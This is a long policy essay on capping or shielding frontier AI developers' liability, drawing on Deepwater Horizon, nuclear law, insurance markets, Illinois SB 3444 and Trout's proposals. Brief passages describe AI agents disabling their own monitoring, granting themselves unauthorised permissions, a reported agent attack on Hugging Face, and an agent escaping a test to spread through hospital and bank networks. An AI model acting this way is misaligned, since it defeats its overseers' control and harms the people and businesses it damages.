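| Dali, 2024 | $44 million sought | At least $2.35 billion in settlements | Given up in settlements, undecided for the rest | The ship's owner, manager and insurers; many businesses bore their own losses |

What victims received depended more on how much money was available than on the legal limit. BP and the companies that owned and managed the Dali had large resources or insurance, and paid many times their limits. The Prestige's owner lost the right to limit its liability, and the Lac-Mégantic railway didn't rely on a limit, but neither could pay for more than a small part of the harm.

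Governments have also paid victims both with and without a cap. Japan had unlimited liability and South Korea applied a limit, but both states stepped in because they were unwilling to leave victims unpaid. A cap affects whether the state can later recover its money from the company. It doesn't ensure that taxpayers will cover losses above the limit. After the Dali's collision, businesses without damaged property could turn to neither the companies nor a government fund for compensation.

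These cases can't show how often limits hold, because they were chosen for being famous. Disasters usually become famous when losses are enormous, which is also when governments and claimants have the strongest reasons to attack a limit. Nobody writes much about a collision that costs twice the legal limit and ends with the claimants accepting payment for half their losses. Some people never sue once a lawyer has told them about the limit. The table also omits the many small nuclear claims that insurers have paid without reaching any cap.

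A fair sample would probably include many more cases where the limit held, especially after medium-sized accidents. If a company faces $100 million in claims and its liability is capped at $50 million, the president may not demand that it pay more than the cap, and the government may not give the victims special help.

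## Proposals to limit the liability of frontier AI developers

Most proposals to limit the liability of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are liability shields, which free a company from all liability if it meets certain conditions. Few would set a liability cap. If an AI model caused $5 billion of harm, its developer would owe $1 billion under a $1 billion cap, but nothing under a shield if it met the conditions.

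### A cap on the nuclear model

The clearest proposal for a true cap comes from a 2024 paper by Trout, which takes nuclear power as its precedent. He would make developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He leaves the trigger open, but suggests lawmakers could define it by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of something like a biological weapon, or harm to critical infrastructure. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a hospital that used its model. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability.

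Trout argues that without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be too high. He also doubts that more liability always makes a developer more careful, and thinks that raising the cap far above a figure like $200 billion would mainly reduce AI development. He wants to keep insurance affordable because AI could benefit people who never pay for it.

He would set the cap well above what a developer could probably pay from its own funds. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm. Without a cap or insurance, it can lose at most $30 billion. If the law caps its liability at $50 billion and requires it to insure the full amount, its premium reflects $50 billion of possible harm, and victims can collect $50 billion instead of $30 billion. But a developer with $150 billion in assets could pay for the full $100 billion of harm, so the same cap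 would halve what it pays.

Figures in Trout's 2025 paper show how hard it would be to set such a cap. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so some of them might be able to pay more than a $200 billion cap. Trout also estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which is far less than a cap suited to Alphabet's assets. Lowering the cap to that amount so that it could be fully insured would spare Alphabet most of the cost of a catastrophe.

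Trout's scheme relies mainly on compulsory insurance, which doesn't depend on the cap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a limited maximum loss among its tests of whether a risk is insurable, but it counts the limits in insurers' own policies toward that test.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers might voluntarily adopt strict safety and documentation standards, certified by a federal body, in exchange for a cap on their liability. It doesn't propose a figure for the cap. The paper cites the nuclear liability cap as a model, but nuclear operators needed a license with or without the cap, so their case is weak evidence that companies will volunteer for stricter standards.

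Safety standards can already affect liability without a cap. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not having a working radio aboard, even though most tugboats didn't have one. A court could similarly decide that an AI developer should have followed a published safety standard that its competitors ignored.

### The Illinois shield

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms" under certain conditions. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

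A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The shield would therefore have protected developers only after the worst accidents. A developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of property damage would have faced ordinary liability, but could have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1.1 billion.

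A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its safety tests. These conditions were undemanding. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer tested for critical harms and what it might do if a model proved dangerous. The developer had to explain whether outsiders would check the model, but it didn't have to use any. It could redact trade secrets, and it could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

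A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Federal testing would have been a more serious condition, since someone outside the company would have examined the model, but the bill didn't require the model to pass.

The best argument for the shield is that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model and companies need clear rules. But after a disaster, a court would still have had to decide whether the developer was reckless. In BP's case, Judge Barbier treated gross negligence as less than recklessness, and on that reading the shield could also have protected a grossly negligent AI developer from liability.

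OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it wanted states to adopt consistent safety rules, with similar penalties for breaking them. The statement didn't mention the liability shield. Consistent reporting rules are a reasonable goal, but SB 3444 didn't require developers to publish anything unless they wanted the shield.

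Anthropic, another leading developer, opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That phrase overstates the bill's protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable, as would developers whose models caused smaller harms. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to have their safety plans independently audited and to report serious incidents.

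The Senate never voted on SB 3444. It extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the bill as in committee in July.

Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Act requires large developers to report on the risks of their models. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that it gives individuals no right to sue. This differs from a liability shield, because a law that creates no new right to sue can still leave victims free to use existing ones.

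The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would also protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known limitations, and reckless developers would get no protection. A patient could still sue the doctor. The Act would rarely matter in a catastrophe, because there would often be no professional between the model and its victims.

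### Proposals for more liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would do almost the opposite of SB 3444. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, with no cap on damages. It would apply if AI caused 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could be added up over 12 months, so a developer could be strictly liable even if its model did the damage in many small accidents.

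The bill treats frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category for activities that remain seriously dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable. If a startup adapted a large company's model and the result caused a disaster, victims could claim full damages from the large company, which could then ask the startup to contribute. Businesses and people who only used the model wouldn't be liable under the bill, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

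A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Companies would find it very difficult to monitor how people use a published model or to withdraw it, so some might stop publishing their most capable models. Supporters of the bill might consider that a benefit, but it would also prevent many harmless uses.

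The bill's main gap is that it doesn't require insurance or proof of funds, so it would do little for the victims of a small developer that went bankrupt.

Suppose an AI agent starts fires in clothing warehouses without any human involvement. In the table, a careless developer is negligent but not reckless, and a careful one isn't negligent. Every developer has published the required reports and can pay. The last row assumes that Trout's scheme would start at $1 billion of damage and have a cap well above $5 billion.

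| Rule | $900 million of damage, careless developer | $5 billion, careless developer | $5 billion, careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $900 million | $5 billion | $0 |
| Negligence with a $1 billion cap | $900 million | $1 billion | $0 |
| SB 3444 | $900 million | $0 | $0 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | $900 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Trout's 2024 scheme | $900 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |

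Even a low cap would give the careless developer more reason to prevent the $5 billion fire than SB 3444 would.

Another Illinois proposal would have extended ordinary product liability to AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would have let people sue a developer over a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. A business that used the AI could have been liable as a developer if it had substantially changed the product.

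The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a developer was also risking a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. For example, if an AI agent disabled its own monitoring and lost a customer $2 million, a jury could add punitive damages for the disaster the agent might have caused. Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts would have to guess how closely the small accident was related to the possible disaster, and that such damages might be unconstitutional. He also suspects that developers would consider lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

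### What insurers cover

Insurers already cover many ordinary AI accidents, often without having intended to. Trout describes three kinds of policy that might pay if someone sued a developer. Professional liability insurance for technology companies could cover claims that an AI agent gave a client wrong information. General liability insurance could cover injuries or property damage, and some cyber policies might cover a security flaw that the AI created. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far.

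Insurers call this "silent" cover, because they haven't named the risk or charged for it. By late 2025 they had begun to exclude AI. Trout cites new exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which supplies standard wording for general liability policies. But a few insurers now offer cover written specifically for AI. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) mentions pilot policies for losses caused by chatbots that make things up. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is one of the new companies that specialize in AI cover.

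*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is becoming harder to insure because its capabilities are improving faster than its reliability. It cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so they don't prove the underwriters wrong, but the difference is large enough to justify checking.

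More than 80% of AI deployments depend on just three developers. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses and 600 of them use the same model, one fault in that model could produce 600 claims in a week. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at these developers until they can measure the risk. A business whose policy had that exclusion would have to recover such losses from the developer. If the developer were shielded from liability, the business might have nobody to claim from.

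Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures. Policies also limit what they pay for a single incident. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million unless the government intervenes.

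Per dollar of cover, those prices are roughly 27 to 45 times the price of liability insurance for a US nuclear site. At 10%, an insurer would roughly break even if it paid the full amount once every ten years, and insurers probably don't expect catastrophes that often. They charge more when they can't estimate a risk, and they have almost no past losses or court decisions to base an estimate on.

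Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary business insurance. They think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of it by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents, agreed on safety standards and tested models before insuring them. Testing matters because records of past losses quickly go out of date as models change.

### When insurance would make developers safer

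Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces accidents even though it leaves the insured company with less to lose. He finds that it has the most potential to do so for catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. A developer has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from inventing refund policies, because customers would otherwise leave, but it has much less reason to spend money on preventing a rare biological attack, especially while it is racing competitors for customers.

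He had previously thought the judgment-proof problem was the main reason developers might be careless, and was surprised to change his mind. He concluded that the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20 billion liability, though many startups might not. Startups' finances have changed quickly since then. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a figure far above Trout's of about $2 billion the year before. Revenue isn't the same as money available for victims, but a company that size can borrow or raise money much more easily.

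Trout now thinks competition is a bigger problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He acknowledges that this is an intuition, but he also points to reports of developers rushing safety tests or running them after releasing a model.

He proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and the policy couldn't exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Developers couldn't use captive insurers like BP's Jupiter, which provide no outside check on safety.

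Few insurers would volunteer to provide cover, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. He prefers the mutual because developers could lend it their engineers and because it would return any surplus to its members, which would give them a reason to fund safety research that benefits them all.

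The mutual would have a harder job than its nuclear equivalent because AI developers compete fiercely and might not trust an insurer staffed by engineers from rival companies. Most nuclear utilities didn't compete for the same customers, so they had little to lose by sharing safety information.

Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price each developer's risk accurately, because insurers have had difficulties with cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company unless it takes particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require extra login checks. They can also charge more to companies that deploy AI widely or in risky industries. Higher premiums would at least discourage companies from deploying AI too fast, even if they didn't reward every precaution.

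Insurers' past record partly supports both sides. In 2017 two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but US cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, while insurers covering lost business had not prepared for long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even uncertain ones, but fail badly with those they haven't. For AI, they may be able to price the risk of a stolen model or a cyberattack but miss a new kind of failure.

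Trout's plan would work best with strict liability. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could reduce claims by keeping safety standards low. A shield like SB 3444's would be worse, because the insurer would rarely have to pay for a catastrophe and so would have little reason to prevent one.

The plan doesn't need a liability cap, because the compulsory policies would have their own limits. Trout writes that a cap would lower premiums but might make developers less careful, though he thinks this danger would be small if the cap were high.

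### A public backstop for the largest losses

Some AI disasters could be too large for any developer or insurer to cover. Trout and colleagues warn that one causing about $100 billion in direct damage could, at worst, cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance delayed construction and grounded aircraft. For the largest losses, they suggest a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Many contributors work for insurers, brokers or AI developers, whose industries would gain if taxpayers took on part of the risk.

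Trout's plan would make developers pay for a government backstop. He argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help, so it already carries the risk and should charge for it. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer would pay a fee based on the estimated risk. This would improve on the fees the government once charged nuclear plants for its guarantee. Those fees depended on a reactor's power, so owners couldn't reduce them by making a reactor safer in other ways.

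The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict on average that 10% of them will give a high estimate and 20% do, those who gave it earn a reward. A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could leave out that developer's answer when setting its fee.

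The method rewards experts for honesty, but it can't ensure that they are right about a disaster that has never happened. If none of them has thought of a particular failure, the fee won't account for it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

He would spend part of the fees on safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several developers supported. Under the standard formula for this kind of funding, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million more from the government, while a project that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would favor research that the whole industry needs but no single company wants to pay for.

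If a catastrophe left nobody to compensate, the fee would work only as a tax, giving developers a reason to reduce the risk beforehand.

Tran asks whether public money should support private AI companies at all, since AI doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does. Trout's fee would partly address this objection if it covered the expected losses, whereas a free guarantee would subsidize the developers.

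A national scheme would also need a rule on whether to compensate people abroad. In one of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients inaccurate advice. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is uncertain whether they could recover anything from the American developer.

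## What the oil spill implies for limits on AI liability

The Deepwater Horizon spill seems to support a simple argument against limiting the liability of AI developers: the liability cap for oil spills did not limit what BP paid, and a cap for AI developers would have the same weaknesses, so it would fail too.

The first premise is true of BP, which waived its cap and would almost certainly have lost it anyway. The second is mostly wrong, because the proposed AI limits have fewer exceptions than the oil cap and fewer other laws would make a developer pay for the same accident. A limit on AI liability would therefore probably protect a developer better than the oil cap protected BP, and victims of a large accident would collect less.

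### Few safety rules to break

The oil cap's broadest exception applies when a violation of a federal safety rule causes the spill. Claimants would find it hard to lift an AI cap that had the same exception, because Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models by 1 December 2026.

Several proposals could change that. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bill's two authors was still reworking it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

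California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Capitol News Illinois reported, and sets reporting standards for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. If a liability cap has an exception only for violations of federal rules, breaking a state law wouldn't lift the cap. Legislators could extend the exception to state rules, as Louisiana did in its own oil cap.

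A reporting rule is also a weak basis for lifting a cap, because the violation has to cause the harm. Suppose a developer reports a dangerous incident three weeks late, and its model later shuts down a power grid. The late report caused the blackout only if someone who received it on time would have prevented the attack. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models could attack power grids would help claimants much more.

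Some uses of AI have detailed rules. Kierans and colleagues describe aviation standards that require companies to document and trace the software in aircraft. An exception to the liability cap for broken rules might therefore work after a plane crash, but not after a general-purpose model attacked a power grid.

Congress could also write a rule as broad as the one on cementing offshore wells. For example, it could require developers to prevent their models from breaking into other people's computers. If courts read that rule the way Judge Barbier read the cementing rule in 2014, the break-in itself would prove the violation, and the cap would give developers almost no protection in that kind of accident. How much an AI cap would protect developers depends heavily on safety rules that Congress hasn't written yet.

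### What a court would expect of a careful developer

Where no specific rule applies, a court would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. It might look to voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which Kierans and colleagues suggest.

The court would also consider how dangerous the activity was. At Macondo, BP's own classification of the well as higher-risk helped raise the standard of care. AI developers have published much stronger warnings. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company warned investors that its models could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. A claimant could argue that a company that believes this must take extraordinary care.

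But claimants would still have to show which precaution the developer should have taken. That question was unusually easy for the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in the Macondo case, because every expert, including BP's, agreed that the crew shouldn't have treated the pressure test as a success. Experts on AI might disagree about whether a worrying test result should have stopped a release, which would make negligence hard to prove and recklessness even harder.

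### The Macondo companies under a recklessness test

SB 3444, the Illinois bill, would have denied its liability shield to reckless developers. Applied to the Macondo spill, the same test would have shielded Transocean and Halliburton, which Barbier found negligent, but not BP, which he found reckless. Transocean and Halliburton together had 33% of the fault, so if each company owed only its own share of a $30 billion loss, the shield would have cost victims $9.9 billion.

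The ruling on Transocean shows how much carelessness the test allows. The company knew that its crews lacked training on a key piece of safety equipment. But Barbier pointed out that the drill crew had noticed and reacted to several warning signs, and he thought their wrong response to one of them "hardly reflects a conscious disregard for a known risk". An AI developer could know that its monitoring staff needed more training and still keep its liability protection if those staff failed to stop a runaway agent.

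Even BP might have kept the Illinois bill's liability shield, depending on whose recklessness counted. Barbier counted its employees' recklessness against the company for the Clean Water Act penalty but not for punitive damages, because those employees did not make company policy. The bill refers only to what "the developer" caused and doesn't mention employees or contractors. If a court had applied the punitive damages rule to the bill, BP would have been protected. At an AI company, the person who misreads a safety test may also be an engineer with no say over policy, so the omission could decide whether the company is protected.

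SB 3444 was stricter than the oil cap in one respect. A developer had to follow its published safety protocol before releasing a model, and claimants didn't have to prove that a breach caused the harm. A developer that promised five tests and ran four could lose the shield even if the missing test had nothing to do with the disaster. Developers would have an obvious reason to promise as little as possible, and they could easily do so because the bill required only a high-level summary.

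The liability shield would also have ended if the federal government had adopted overlapping, binding requirements for frontier developers.

### Tracing the harm to a developer

Victims of an offshore spill can claim from the well's leaseholder, who is on record, but harm from AI can involve many more parties. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that a software company built on a developer's model, and a criminal tricks the agent into sending him $200 million. The criminal disappears, and the bank, the software company and the developer blame each other.

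One proposed answer is to make AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm. A Senate discussion draft from March would do this, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If a cap protected only the developer, claimants could pursue the deployer for the rest, but the deployer would often have less money than the developer.

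The developer can also argue in its defense that the criminal's decision, not its model, caused the harm. Nuclear law offers a precedent for rejecting this argument. Kierans and colleagues explain that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want a similar principle for AI. SB 3444 would have done the opposite by shielding developers from liability for weapons that a model had "materially enabled" someone else to create or use. A developer with poor safeguards would have been protected from claims as long as it wasn't reckless.

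The clearest AI case of 2026 is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. As a liability case, this is closer to Macondo than to misuse by a criminal, since the developer ran the agents itself and no outsider was involved. There is also an identifiable victim. OpenAI's acknowledgment is not an acceptance of legal liability, but it would make it difficult to blame anyone else.

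Developers will also find it harder to call such cases unforeseeable once they have disclosed similar behavior to investors. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given".

SB 3444 would have shielded a developer from claims over such an intrusion only if the damage reached the bill's threshold for critical harm.

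### Payments that a limit would not cover

The cap did not apply to much of what BP paid, including a Clean Water Act penalty that rose with every barrel spilled. Congress has created no equivalent for AI, such as a fine for each computer that a model damages. An AI developer with a valid cap would therefore avoid a larger share of the total cost than BP could have.

Investor claims are becoming more likely as AI companies sell shares to the public. A developer that concealed a model's dangers could face claims like those BP settled over its statements to investors. Anthropic's blunt warnings make such a case against it harder to win. The money from these claims would also go mainly to investors and the government, so it wouldn't help a hospital that an AI agent had shut down.

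State law offers victims a better way around a limit. If an AI agent damages factories in Texas, a Texas court applying Texas law might ignore an Illinois liability shield. A federal limit that overrode state law would prevent this.

### Whether a developer could pay

BP could pay for the spill because it was very profitable and had years to do it. Anthropic's finances look quite different. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue in the first half of 2026. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and other financing, and the operating loss was only $693 million, so the net loss is a poor measure of the company's ability to pay.

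By comparison, BP earned about $5.6 billion in the first quarter of 2010. (Companies don't usually have such interim figures audited, so both sets deserve some caution.)

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash on hand, more than six times the size of the trust that BP funded in installments. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If a disaster pushed the company toward bankruptcy, its suppliers could compete with victims for the cash.

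An AI developer's income may also be less secure after an accident than BP's was. BP went on selling oil from its other fields while Macondo leaked. An AI developer might have to withdraw the model that caused the harm, and that model could be the source of most of its revenue.

Its other assets could lose value just as quickly. Trout notes that the smaller developers' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff. California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff could leave for a rival. Investors' valuations can change even faster. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

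Other developers' ability to pay varies widely. Trout, relying on press reports rather than audited accounts, put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and its loss at about $5 billion. He thought it might have to raise new capital to meet a sudden $20 billion liability. His figures for OpenAI are now badly out of date. Alphabet probably could pay that much, but Cohere, a smaller developer with annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2025, couldn't have.

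### Whether a developer would waive its limit

A rich AI developer could waive a liability cap, as BP did, but it might face less pressure to do so. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, and the victims lived in five states with governors and senators to speak for them. An AI accident might last an hour and harm people in 50 countries, most of whom have no influence over the American government.

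BP also couldn't deny that the oil came from its well. A developer whose own agents had caused the damage would be in much the same position, and might decide that it would lose too many customers by relying on a cap. If a terrorist had used its model, the developer could blame the terrorist and say it had no reason to pay more than the law required.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it would value a liability shield, but lobbying before a disaster is weak evidence of what a company would do afterward. Insurance could also discourage a developer from waiving its cap, because policies often exclude liabilities that a company takes on voluntarily. The developer might then have to pay everything above the cap from its own funds.

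### A $50 billion loss under four rules

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and spreads through the computers of hospitals, banks and power companies. The government spends $10 billion on the emergency response, and people and businesses lose $40 billion. The total is half the cost of the $100 billion disaster that Trout and colleagues describe.

The developer was negligent but not reckless, and it broke no federal safety rule. It has $30 billion that claimants can reach and $500 million of insurance. If there isn't enough money for everyone, private victims get paid before the government. The four rules are:

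- **Oil-style cap:** the developer owes the full cost of the emergency response, but at most $1 billion for other losses.
- **Shield:** the developer has met the conditions and owes nothing.
- **Cap with compulsory insurance:** the developer owes at most $20 billion in total and must insure all of it.
- **Unlimited liability:** the developer owes the full $50 billion.

The table shows who ends up bearing the loss, in billions of dollars, if the government gives victims no extra help.

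| Rule | Developer | Insurers | State | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-style cap | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 39 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Cap with compulsory insurance | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Unlimited liability | 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

The oil-style cap makes the developer pay $10.5 billion, but almost all the money goes to the government. Victims receive only $1 billion more than under the shield. If a violation of a federal rule had caused the accident, the cap would not apply and the result would match the last row.

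Unlimited liability is best for victims in this example because the developer has $30 billion. If the developer had only $5 billion, victims would bear $34.5 billion of the loss without a cap and $20 billion with the insured cap. If it had $100 billion, they would bear nothing without a cap and still $20 billion with the insured cap. Victims do equally well under the two rules when the developer has $19.5 billion of its own.

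The developer would also have to pay for the insured cap every year. Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for catastrophic cover, so $20 billion of cover would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion a year, or roughly 4% to 6% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. But those prices apply to policies of a few hundred million dollars, and $20 billion is Trout's upper estimate of what any company in any industry can buy.

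### The best case for a cap

Unlimited liability doesn't give developers the money to pay claims, and they can buy very little insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the shortage, but Anthropic has also warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

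OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. The company had also discussed setting up a captive insurer, as BP did with Jupiter. Insurers are withdrawing AI cover from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in general liability insurance filings across 49 states.

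The main obstacle is still that one fault could harm many businesses at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not the losses from a failure that hits many companies at once. Limits in individual policies don't solve this problem. If 5,000 businesses each have a $10 million policy and the same model harms all of them, insurers could owe $50 billion.

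A cap on total liability for an accident could help insurers if the law also made the developer the only company victims could sue. Insurers would then know the most they could owe for liability, however many businesses used the model. Forty insurers could each take $500 million of a $20 billion cap. This is a better argument than the general claim that insurers need caps, because ordinary policy limits don't limit the total owed across all those businesses.

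Even so, much of the benefit comes from making only one company liable. If Congress made only the developer liable and required it to hold a $20 billion policy, insurers would know their maximum loss even without a cap on what the developer owed. In the $50 billion example, the insurers would pay $20 billion and the developer would pay the other $30 billion, so victims and the government would recover everything.

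Developers might refuse to support such a law or move abroad to avoid it. Lawmakers might have to offer a cap to get them to agree, as they did with the companies that built nuclear plants. With a startup that has $5 billion, that could be a good bargain for the public, because the cap would come with $20 billion of insurance that victims couldn't otherwise collect. But if the developer had Anthropic's cash, the same bargain could cost victims and the government up to $30 billion.
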